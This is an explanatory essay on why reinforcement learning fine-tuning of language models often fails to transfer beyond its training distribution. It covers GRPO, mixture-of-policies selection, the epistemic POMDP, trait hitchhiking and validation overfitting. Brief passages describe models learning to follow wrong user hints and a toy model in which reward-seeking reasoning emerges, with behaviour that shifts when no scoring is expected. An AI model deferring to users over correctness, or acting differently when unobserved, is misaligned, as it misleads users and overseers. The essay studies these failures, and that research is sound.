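# When reinforcement learning fine-tuning raises scores on its own distribution but not beyond it

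## What is being optimised, and what is being claimed

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning trains a model further by scoring its own attempts at a set of tasks, then making high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use it to improve language models at mathematics, programming and web navigation, and also use it on models that control robots. Each training run covers a limited selection of tasks, but developers usually want the model to improve on other tasks too. Sometimes it does, but in other cases scores rise only on tasks like those used in training.

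Suppose a team fine-tunes a model to write database queries, using only training tasks about online shops. On 100 shop tasks kept out of training, the model solves 45 before fine-tuning and 65 after. On 100 tasks about hospital records, where the tables have a different layout, it solves 40 both before and after. The 20-point gain is useful to anyone who needs shop queries, but the hospital score doesn't support the broader claim that the model got better at writing queries.

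A few terms make the difference easier to state. A *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses; Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, uses the word for whichever model is in training. A *reward* is a number that scores a response. For mathematics and code a program often supplies it, by checking the final answer or running tests, and returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong. (Most rewards are proxies, which stand in for what people want and can come apart from it.) A *task distribution* is a source of tasks, including how often each kind of task turns up. With these, the goal of reward fine-tuning fits on one line:

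$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, D for the training distribution, π for the policy and R for the reward. J is the average reward of the model's responses to prompts from D. Hospital tasks don't occur in the team's D, so the model's responses to them don't affect J.

Tasks from the same source as the training data are *in-distribution* (ID), even if the model has never seen those particular tasks. Tasks from a source that differs in some stated respect, such as topic or format, are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Tasks also differ in how people use them. The *training set* is used to adjust the weights, and the *validation set* is used to choose between settings or between *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. A *held-out set* is used for neither. The hospital tasks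 become validation tasks, though still OOD, once the team sees the 40, changes a setting and tries again.

### One training step, with eight answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now one of the most common algorithms for this kind of training. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect, then compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO removes the second model and compares each answer's reward with the rewards for the policy's other answers to the same question.

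A step on one question goes like this:

1. The policy produces a group of answers.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is that answer's *advantage*.
4. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

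The full method also constrains the policy in two ways. Within a single update, shifting the probabilities beyond a set limit brings no further gain in the objective. A separate penalty discourages the policy from drifting from a frozen earlier copy of itself, though Lambert notes that many recent reasoning runs omit it.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. When k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is √(k(G−k))/G, which here is √12/8 ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two positive advantages and six negative ones add up to zero.

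If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on that step. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a stronger result, that the size of the update scales exactly with the group's standard deviation, which peaks when the answers split evenly between right and wrong. Unanimous groups are common, since even a model that solves a question 5% of the time will get all eight attempts wrong about two times in three. On Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 problems with measured solve rates, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. The training set therefore affects the model mainly through tasks that the current model sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

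The division in step 3 also changes what the training optimises. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified it as a source of bias because it weights questions unequally according to their difficulty. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out, which changes the advantages in the example to +0.75 and −0.25. According to Bay and Yearick, with large groups GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate on a question, while Dr. GRPO raises the average of p itself. Under GRPO, a one-point improvement on a question with a 5% success rate therefore counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on a question at 50%. So even on the training tasks, GRPO does not quite optimise the accuracy that a team reports.

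### Supervised fine-tuning learns from someone else's answers

The usual alternative, and often the stage before, is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses by raising the probability of each one given its prompt. *DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO in a common form, where each update uses a source of responses and a weight for each response. In SFT, the responses come from a fixed dataset and each has a weight of 1. In GRPO, they come from the current policy, and the weights depend on the rewards and can be negative.

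SFT can therefore teach the model a solution it would never have found, whereas GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model itself samples. The results in *DeepSeekMath* are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning improved the accuracy of the majority vote over many sampled answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was right.

Imitation has its own drawback, which *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a card game in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 5, 4, 10 and 7, both (7−5)×10+4 and 4+10×(7−5) are correct. If the dataset contains only the first formula, SFT makes the model more likely to write that one and less likely to write the other, whereas a reward for reaching 24 is the same for both.

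In several direct comparisons, reward fine-tuning transferred better than SFT, meaning that it had a better effect on OOD performance. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) found that models trained by reward coped with changed rules and visual conditions, while models trained by SFT seemed to have memorised the training rules. Some SFT was still necessary first to stabilise the answer format. For robot control, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites OOD success rates of about 0.75 after reward training and 0.55 after SFT, and reports similar results from its own reproduction. There is also some evidence from inside the models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that SFT quickly introduced highly specialised internal features, whereas reward training largely preserved the representations of the *base model*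 (the model before fine-tuning).

These comparisons rank one kind of training against another. An RL-trained model can score higher than an SFT model on out-of-distribution tasks and still score lower than the base model.

### Choosing a checkpoint is also optimisation

Training a model's weights on a distribution optimises against it, and so does selection, in which a person or a program tries several checkpoints, prompts or settings and keeps the one with the best score. When that score comes from validation tasks, they affect which version is kept, even though the model never trains on them. Repeating the selection many times can also inflate the validation score.

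In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on a small model that had to infer how DNA variants lead to disease. In-distribution (ID) accuracy rose from roughly 0.68 after one pass through the data to about 0.90 after sixteen. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, measured on unfamiliar molecular networks, peaked at around 0.73 after two to four passes, then fell to about 0.68 by the thirty-second. They started reward training from the SFT checkpoints with the strongest validation performance, which for this model meant eight passes. Validation performance and OOD accuracy had diverged by then, so this choice skipped the checkpoints that were best OOD. It may still have suited their purposes, and reward training then added about 0.05 to OOD accuracy on the DNA task.

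### "It doesn't generalise" can mean three different things

People use the phrase for a model that improves less outside its training distribution than within it, for one that doesn't improve outside it at all, and for one that gets worse there. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found all three in a single set of experiments. They trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO, using eight attempts per task, in one text-based environment at a time. Then they tested each model in that environment and four others. The changes below are in percentage points, relative to the model before training.

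| Model and training environment | Change there | Average change in the other four | Range across the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, WebShop (online shopping) | +72.6 | +6.3 | +2.2 to +9.9 |
| 3B, TextCraft (crafting game) | +59.4 | −0.7 | −2.2 to +1.9 |
| 7B, BabyAI (grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 to +5.6 |

The shopping run transferred weakly. The crafting run barely changed scores elsewhere, and −0.7 shouldn't be called a loss without an estimate of the noise. The grid-world run lowered the average score elsewhere, but its effects were uneven. The model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, while its TextCraft score rose from 33.6 to 39.3, so that run would look much worse to someone who wants a shopping assistant than to someone who wants a crafting assistant.

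Distinguishing the three runs requires scores on each distribution from before and after fine-tuning. In all three, the model improved more on its training distribution than elsewhere, so the size of that difference isn't enough to distinguish them. Final scores alone aren't enough either, because one set of tasks may be harder than another.

A fourth possibility is that the gain carries over in full. *DeepSeekMath* restricted its reward training to questions related to two English-language benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and the model gained 5.3 and 4.9 points on them. On two Chinese-language benchmarks, which it classes as out-of-domain, the gains were 6.4 and 4.2 points. Xi and colleagues saw something similar when they changed only the difficulty. After training on easier shopping tasks, their 7B model went from 44.1 to 88.1 on easier tasks and from 17.4 to 77.5 on harder ones. The term "OOD"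 is too vague to support a claim by itself, because harder shopping tasks and a household simulator are both OOD for that model, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both.

### A gain can be a return to an earlier level

Some gains are only *recovery*, meaning that they return the model to a level of performance it had before an earlier step lowered it. Whether a gain counts as recovery depends on which earlier model it is compared with.

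In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) provide a very clean case, because they damaged the model on purpose. The original model answered 65.1% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. They used SFT to make it refuse about half the time, which lowered its accuracy to 40%. Reward training on questions with one particular label then raised accuracy on them to 63%, which is 23 points above the model that entered reward training but about two points below the original. Accuracy on the same questions under a different label fell from 40% to zero.

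Recovery can also happen OOD in more ordinary training. Jin and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model through SFT on reasoning data and then reward training on mathematics. Its average over six OOD benchmarks was 55.26 at the best SFT checkpoint, 51.11 at the end of SFT and 54.64 after reward training. Reward training therefore raised the OOD average by 3.5 points but left it 0.6 points below the best SFT checkpoint. The second comparison is slightly unfair to reward training, because choosing a checkpoint by its OOD score probably overstates how good that checkpoint is. Neither comparison is with the base model, so neither shows whether the whole sequence of training helped.

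The team with the database model has a similar choice of baselines. Its model's score rose 20 points on shop tasks, and the team would like to treat that as evidence of improvement on hospital tasks, or on databases it hasn't seen yet. The general question is when a higher reward on one distribution is evidence about performance on another.

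## Why reward on one distribution does not settle behaviour on another

The training objective is easier to examine as a sum over individual prompts:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_x D(x)\,V_\theta(x),\qquad V_\theta(x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

V(x) is the average reward of the model's responses to prompt x, and D(x) is how often that prompt occurs in training. The database team's hospital prompts never occur in training, so D(x) is zero for them. Two models that do equally well on shop tasks therefore have the same J, even if one solves every hospital task and the other solves none.

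If the policy were a lookup table, with a separate row of probabilities for each prompt, training on shop tasks would leave every hospital row as it was. But a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update based on shop tasks usually changes its hospital responses too. For a small update, calculus gives the approximate effect. Write g_shop for the gradient of the average shop reward, which is the direction in which a change to the weights raises that reward fastest, and g_hosp for the gradient of the average hospital reward. A step of size ε along g_shop changes the two averages by

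$$\Delta J_{\text{shop}}\approx\varepsilon\,\lVert g_{\text{shop}}\rVert^2,\qquad \Delta J_{\text{hosp}}\approx\varepsilon\;g_{\text{hosp}}\cdot g_{\text{shop}}$$

The shop term can't be negative. The hospital term is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, negative if they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero if they are perpendicular. The team can't determine which case it is in from shop rewards alone. The penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model doesn't show this either, because the algorithm computes it on responses to the training prompts.

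The model's behaviour on hospital tasks therefore depends on what it could already do and on what those tasks share with the training tasks. Researchers have worked out several ways in which the training score can rise while performance elsewhere falls.

### Training can select among behaviours the model already has

A model often has more than one way of responding to a prompt. The database model might sometimes read the table definitions before writing a query, and sometimes guess the column names. Barzdukas and colleagues, who built the deliberately damaged model described earlier, treat such a model as a mixture of *conditional policies*. Each conditional policy is a complete pattern of behaviour, which may include responding differently to different kinds of prompt. With N of them, the model is

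$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

where w_i is the probability that the model responds in the manner of policy i, and the weights add up to 1. (These are mixture weights, a handful of probabilities, and not the network's millions of parameters.) In the simplest version of the theory, training changes the mixture weights and leaves the policies themselves alone.

Let r_i be the average reward of policy i on the training tasks. The objective is then the weighted average r̄ = Σ w_i r_i. To keep the weights positive and summing to 1, write each as a softmax of an unconstrained number η_i, called a logit, so that w_i = e^{η_i}/Σ_j e^{η_j}. Raising η_i slightly increases w_i at the rate w_i(1 − w_i) and decreases every other w_j at the rate w_i w_j. Putting those rates into the objective gives

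$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\eta_i}=w_i(1-w_i)\,r_i-\sum_{j\neq i}w_iw_j\,r_j=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

A policy's logit goes up if the policy earns more than the current average and down if it earns less, so the logit of a policy that is right most of the time still falls when the average is higher. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on reasoning models that lose their variety of strategies, reaches a similar result in a different way. According to the paper, training can push down a correct strategy that is difficult and specific to one field in favour of an easier, more widely usable one, such as brute computation.

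Now suppose that policy A earns 0.8 on the training tasks and 0.2 elsewhere, while policy B earns 0.7 on both. The model starts with equal weights, so the average training reward is 0.75. A's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.75) = 0.025 and B's falls at the same rate. As A takes over, the averages change like this:

| Weight on policy A | Average training reward | Average reward elsewhere |
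|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.450 |
| 75% | 0.775 | 0.325 |
| 90% | 0.790 | 0.250 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.200 |

For each point gained in training, the score elsewhere falls by five points. Neither policy became better or worse at anything during training. The equation for the logits does not include the 0.2 and the 0.7 in the right-hand column, so training would have had the same outcome whatever their values.

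Barzdukas and colleagues proved two results about these dynamics, assuming continuous gradient ascent and policies whose training rewards are not all equal. The first, which they call *concentration*, is that the weight of every policy with less than the highest training reward goes to zero as training continues forever. A real run may stop long before that limit. If policy A had started with a weight of 1% instead of 50%, its logit would at first have risen about 25 times more slowly.

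Their other result, *amplification*, concerns policies that tie for the highest reward, r*. If policy i starts with more weight than policy j, the ratio w_i/w_j keeps growing as long as some weight remains on worse policies. This follows from the logit equation, which implies that the logarithm of the ratio changes at the rate (w_i − w_j)(r* − r̄). Suppose two tied policies start at 40% and 20%, and a weaker one starts at 40%. By the time the weaker one has fallen to 2%, the tied policies are at 84% and 14%, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to 6. If the smaller one was the only policy that worked outside training, its weight has fallen even though it earned the same reward as the larger one.

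When the training tasks can't separate two behaviours, the starting model strongly influences which one survives. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this tendency "rich-get-richer" dynamics. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which behaviour tends to prevail by training agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 different training pipelines, and observing them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drove how the agents' goals generalised.

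### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether a language model would behave like the mixture by building one that was close to a mixture. They started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model from Google, and ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions. Each question came in two versions, differing only in a first line that read "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They then wrote example responses for two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Every response opens with the character's name to identify the policy that produced it.

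The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on 1,500 examples, one for each combination of two characters, two labels and 375 questions. The model then responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. When the researchers started its response with "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", it continued in the right character under both labels, which is good evidence that it had learned two distinct policies rather than one muddled habit of refusing.

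The reward training used 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded correct answers regardless of the name. Over five runs with different random seeds, the share of Alice responses rose to nearly 100%. This explains why accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell to zero under label B. Training under label B selected Bob and produced the opposite pattern. The questions are the same under both labels, so neither harder questions nor missing knowledge can explain the drop to zero.

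Under the theory, doubling the share of Alice responses should roughly double accuracy under label A, to about 0.80, but it was only 0.63. The researchers attribute this gap to having the model choose its most probable next token at every step when they measured accuracy, which magnifies small imbalances between Alice and Bob in the starting mixture. In preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

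The same pattern held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It held when the unhelpful character gave a specific wrong answer (the letter after the right one) instead of refusing, and when Alice and Bob were replaced by policies that reasoned in English and in Chinese. It also held when two different question sets, one of them a reading test, replaced the artificial labels.

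A larger version had six labels, and reward training on three of them taught the model to refuse under the other three. Another version used years as labels. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. A further round on 2026 tasks fixed performance on those tasks but not on 2027 tasks. This is a concern for any plan to deal with new failures by regularly retraining on the latest data, since the scores would look fine after every round.

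All these models failed because the researchers had installed the failure beforehand. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is deliberately simple and may not closely resemble natural failures, and they present it as an existence proof. It shows that reward training can select a policy that does badly elsewhere, even when the model can already do well there, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning does this.

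The assumption that the policies stay fixed is also questionable outside a toy model. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) asked whether reward training only amplifies simple skills the base model already has or combines them into new strategies. They used an artificial grammar of rewriting rules so that they knew exactly what the model had encountered in pretraining, and concluded that reward training does build new strategies. The pressure towards high training reward applies to these strategies too, but because they arise during training, a team can't list every behaviour its model might end up with by sampling from the base model.

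### With few training tasks, a fragile strategy can look best

Alice's failure requires the training prompts to differ from the rest in some way, even if only by a label. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that can occur even when new tasks come from exactly the same source as the training tasks.

Their example is a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters to feed them. It can peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. The map always identifies the right enclosure, so the only difficulty is reading it. In its training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly and so find the otters 100% of the time. Standard reinforcement learning will therefore teach it to read maps.

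In a new zoo, the robot meets a map it has never seen. If it reads 80% of new maps correctly, its success rate there is 80%, and it would have done better to peek. Reading the map is the better choice only if the robot can read more than 95% of new maps. With enough training zoos it could reach that level, and the problem would disappear. The robot can fail just because it trained on too few zoos, even if the new ones don't differ systematically from those in training.

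Something similar could happen to the database model. Suppose that looking up column names in the table definitions works 95% of the time for any shop, because the model occasionally misreads a long definition, while remembering the names works every time for the dozen shops in the training set. Remembering then earns more reward on those shops, but it could fail on a new shop that uses different names.

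Ghosh and colleagues also tested a problem close to ordinary image classification. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode, while a wrong one loses a point and lets the agent guess again. They trained an agent with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a limited set of images. On new images, it either guessed correctly at once or kept repeating the same wrong guess. Two modified agents matched its training performance but did better on new images. After a wrong first guess, one guessed at random and the other worked through the remaining labels by elimination.

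Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten labels, the first guess is right for 90% of new images, and an episode stops after 100 guesses. The agent that repeats itself makes 100 wrong guesses on each image it first gets wrong, or an average of 10 per image across all new images. An agent that instead tries the other nine labels in random order averages five wrong guesses on those images, including the first, or 0.5 per image across all new images. On training images, the first guess is always right and neither agent makes any wrong guesses, so the training reward gives no incentive to learn what to do after a mistake.

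The problem is worse in reinforcement learning than in supervised classification. A classifier gets one attempt at each image, and its best choice is the label it considers most likely, whether or not it has seen the image before. An agent that acts over several steps can gather information, notice that something went wrong and change course. Those abilities help most when the agent is unsure, and after enough training on a fixed set of tasks, it has little uncertainty left about them.

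### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues make the argument precise using the *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard description of a task in reinforcement learning. An MDP specifies the possible states, the available actions, how actions change the state, and the rewards. In a *partially observed* Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see everything about the state that matters to its choice.

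The zoo looks fully observed, because the map contains the otters' location. But the training zoos are consistent with many different rules for reading maps, and the robot has no means of knowing which rule is right for the next zoo. Ghosh and colleagues treat that uncertainty as though it were a hidden part of the state. They call the resulting problem the *epistemic POMDP*, and it works as follows:

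1. Begin with a prior probability for each MDP that might describe the world, and update those probabilities using everything the agent saw in training.
2. At the start of each episode, draw one MDP from the updated probabilities.
3. Let the agent act in that MDP until the episode ends. It sees the usual states, but not which MDP it is in.

In the zookeeper's case, each draw is one way maps might work. The robot's learned way of reading maps is right under some draws and wrong under others, while peeking works 95% of the time under every draw.

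Their Proposition 5.1 connects this imaginary problem to real test performance. If the true MDP comes from the prior, then for any policy π

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M}\big[J_M(\pi)\mid\text{training evidence}\big]$$

where J_M(π) is the average return (total reward per episode) of the policy in MDP M. The right-hand side is the return to expect at test time, given what training has revealed. The policy that does best in the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected test return of any policy. Standard training maximises something else, namely the return on the training contexts as though they were the whole world. In a fully observed MDP, some policy that ignores the past and never randomises is always among the best, and so the DQN agent had no incentive to remember its mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues show that the resulting loss at test time can be arbitrarily large.

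The proposition explains the problem more than it shows how to fix it. Nobody can write down the correct prior over environments for a language model, and even with a prior, finding the exact best policy is intractable in all but the simplest problems. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it by training an ensemble of policies, a method they call LEEP. Their experiments used images and video games, so they don't establish how much of language models' failure to generalise has this cause. Still, the argument applies to language-model agents that browse websites or edit code, because they act over many steps and get feedback as they go.

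A team doing the fine-tuning could catch the map-reading robot's failure more easily than Alice's. The robot would fail on fresh tasks from the training source, because a new zoo is enough to make it fail. Alice refuses under label B, so the team would not discover her refusals by testing her on fresh label-A questions, however many it used.

### Traits can rise because they accompany reward

Rewarding correct answers can also make other features of the answers more common if those features tend to accompany correctness. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this *trait hitchhiking* and compare it to animal breeding. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, later generations also had floppy ears and curled tails.

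A *trait* here is any property of a prompt and response that someone can score, such as length, politeness or agreement with the user. Let s be that score and T its average over the model's responses. For each response, let ω be the ratio of its probability after an update to its probability before. A response with ω = 1.1 has become 10% more likely. Since probabilities add up to 1 both before and after, ω averages exactly 1 under the old policy. The new average of the trait is the old policy's average of ω times the new score, and subtracting the old average gives

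$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how traits change between generations. The covariance is the *selection* term, which is positive when the update favours responses with more of the trait. The other part, the *transmission* term, covers changes in the score of a given response. It is zero for traits that can be read off the text, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. It matters for traits inside the model, such as the strength of an internal feature, which can change for the same text as the weights change.

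Selection can make a trait more common even if the trait itself is not rewarded. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user. If 70% of those answers are correct, compared with 40% of the rest, then 55% of all answers are correct. An update makes every correct answer 9% more likely and every wrong answer 11% less likely, whether or not it agrees with the hint. The share of answers that agree with the hint rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × (0.7 × 1.09 + 0.3 × 0.89) = 0.515. Many such steps can add up to a large change.

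The equation also covers the mixture model. If the trait is "this response begins with *I am Alice*", the trait becomes more common during training through a selection effect, because that opening accompanies correct answers under label A.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the idea on a lookup-table policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A hidden quality determined how likely each action was to earn reward. They marked some actions with a trait that had no effect on reward and varied its association with quality. Under GRPO, the trait became more common when the association was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action displayed the trait, its frequency couldn't change.

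They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and came with a suggestion from "another person", except in a control run with no suggestions. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. To test how much the model deferred, they asked it 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and measured how much more often it chose a wrong option when that option was suggested.

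Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the runs where hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, and in those without hints, the effect of the hint was close to zero by the end. That makes sense because the questions had four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. Always following a hint that is right 90% of the time gets an average reward of 0.9 in training, but zero on questions where every hint is wrong. A team that looked only at scores on the training distribution could easily mistake following hints for doing arithmetic.

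The change predicted by the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. The equation follows from the definitions and must hold exactly if every quantity is known, so this agreement shows only that researchers can estimate the covariance well enough from a limited sample of responses.

Soubki and colleagues also tracked traits that are not visible in the text, using 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of GRPO on grade-school mathematics. They selected the features by how strongly each correlated with reward at the start. They trained only later layers of the network, so a given response's score on each feature stayed fixed and the transmission term was zero. Features with a positive initial correlation generally became stronger, those with a negative one generally became weaker, and uncorrelated features ended up near where they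 began. Most of the change happened within three to five steps, though accuracy on the training tasks kept improving. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of change fairly well, but predicted its size and timing poorly.

In general, a team can't use the equation to predict the outcome of a run, because computing ω requires the model's probabilities after the update. The equation can still help the team work out afterwards where a change came from.

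Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) addresses a related question with a framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. The framework is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can intervene on the cause. Much of the current discussion about why traits spread relies on qualitative arguments, and the framework is also meant to give researchers a common way to test them. Apollo Research reports that experiments across several training pipelines and models support the framework.

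### When the same reasoning predicts good transfer

Reward training can still transfer well. In the mixture example, suppose policy A earned 0.75 elsewhere instead of 0.2. The training run would be identical, but the average reward elsewhere would rise from 0.725 to 0.75 over the run. Selection helps whenever the behaviour that earns most in training also earns more elsewhere than the behaviours it replaces.

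The Price equation turns this into an exact condition. Let the trait be the reward itself, and take the average over hospital prompts instead of shop prompts. A given response to a hospital task is right or wrong regardless of which checkpoint wrote it, so the transmission term is zero and

$$\Delta J_{\text{hosp}}=\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{hosp}}(\omega,R)$$

Training on shop tasks improves the hospital score if it makes correct hospital responses more likely overall. That's likely if the model learned to read table definitions carefully, which helps with hospital queries too, but unlikely if it learned that shops keep prices in a column called "unit_price".

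The zookeeper example suggests that there must also be enough training tasks for the strategy that looks best to be the best one. Which tasks are chosen matters too. If a share q of the training tasks came from elsewhere, policy A in the original example would earn 0.8 − 0.6q in training, and B would overtake it once q exceeded one sixth.

More varied training may also have a drawback. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare behaviours that earn reward without any thought of reward with *reward-seeking* reasoning, in which a model works out what will score well and then does it. The paper hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the toy model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate even when it was very rare at the start. A reward-seeking model could do well on every scored held-out task and still behave differently from what its developers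 wanted when it expects no scoring. The result so far is mathematical and doesn't show that varied training has this effect on real models.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, provides more direct evidence that a narrow reward can reinforce something broadly useful. The researchers compared two OpenAI models that received identical data for 95% of their training compute. For the remaining 5%, one model got more of the standard data and the other got health conversations with rewards for beneficial behaviour, such as honesty about uncertain claims. The health-trained model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests for deception and for cheating on coding tasks. When the researchers drew the 5% from many domains instead, the model beat its baseline on 44 of 53 out-of-distribution evaluations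 and did significantly worse on three. They hypothesize that beneficial behaviour depends more on broad tendencies than on task-specific habits. If so, rewarding honesty about medicine would also strengthen honesty about code.

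## Keeping the validation score honest

Before a team can measure transfer, it has to decide which checkpoint to test. Say the database team saves 20 checkpoints during its run, scores each one on the same validation tasks and keeps the best. The winning score is probably too high, a bias statisticians call the *winner's curse*. A checkpoint comes first partly by being good and partly by being lucky on these particular tasks, and the luck won't carry over to new ones.

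### How lucky the winner is

Suppose all 20 checkpoints have a true success rate of 0.7, so there is nothing to choose between them. With 24 pass/fail validation tasks, the standard error of one checkpoint's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{24}}\approx 0.094$$

The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top checkpoint's score is therefore too high by about 1.87 × 0.094, or roughly 17 points. The team would see a checkpoint at 87% and might credit the training with an improvement that doesn't exist. With 500 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.020 and the inflation to about 4 points.

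Adding tasks reduces the inflation more than dropping candidates does. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves it, while cutting the candidates from 20 to 5 only lowers the multiplier from 1.87 to 1.16.

Real checkpoints aren't independent, which reduces the inflation. They are all scored on the same tasks, so an easy batch raises every score without affecting which checkpoint scores highest. Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to solve and fail the same tasks. If the errors in any two scores have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would cut it from 17 points to about 9. The shared part of the error stays in the score, but it is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

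A small validation set also makes for poor choices. Suppose the checkpoints' true success rates do differ, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors are independent. Under a normal model, the real share of a checkpoint's lead over the average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where τ is the spread of the true rates and σ is the standard error. That share is 22% with 24 tasks and 86% with 500. A checkpoint that leads the average by 17 points on the small set is probably only about 4 points better.

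The team could avoid selection by always keeping the last checkpoint, but performance often rises and falls during reinforcement learning, so the last checkpoint may be worse than an earlier one. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found that two common rules, keeping the last policy and keeping the best of those tested at intervals, could both miss the best policy of the run by a wide margin on simulated control tasks. They recommend choosing by validation within a fixed computing budget. Selection is therefore still worth doing, as long as the team reports the chosen checkpoint's score on tasks that weren't used to select it.

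### When each choice depends on the last score

Choosing from a fixed list does relatively little harm to the validation score. If a team writes down k candidates in advance and scores them all on n tasks, the largest error among the scores scales as √(log k / n), so a thousand candidates are not much worse than twenty. This calculation fails if the team uses earlier scores to decide what to try next.

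Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how badly it can fail with an attack on a competition leaderboard. The hidden answers are a list of yes/no labels, and the attacker knows nothing about them:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each label, take the majority vote of the lists that remain.

Each surviving list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, with 4,000 labels and 500 submissions, the final vote would be right on about 58% of those labels but no better than chance on any others. The best single submission out of 500 would have reached only about 52%. In general, with k submissions and n labels, the attacker's false advantage grows like √(k/n), far faster than the √(log k / n) from picking the best single submission.

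An honest team can do something similar without meaning to if it adjusts the reward, checks the validation score, keeps the changes that seemed to help and then combines them. Each change may have been kept partly because of luck, and that luck accumulates when the changes are combined.

### Revealing less with each answer

A team can reuse the same tasks for longer if each validation score reveals less about them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the basic reason. If everything a team has learned from a set fits into b bits, at most 2^b histories could have led to its next candidate. The team can then treat its adaptive search as a choice from a fixed list of that length, which is manageable if b is small.

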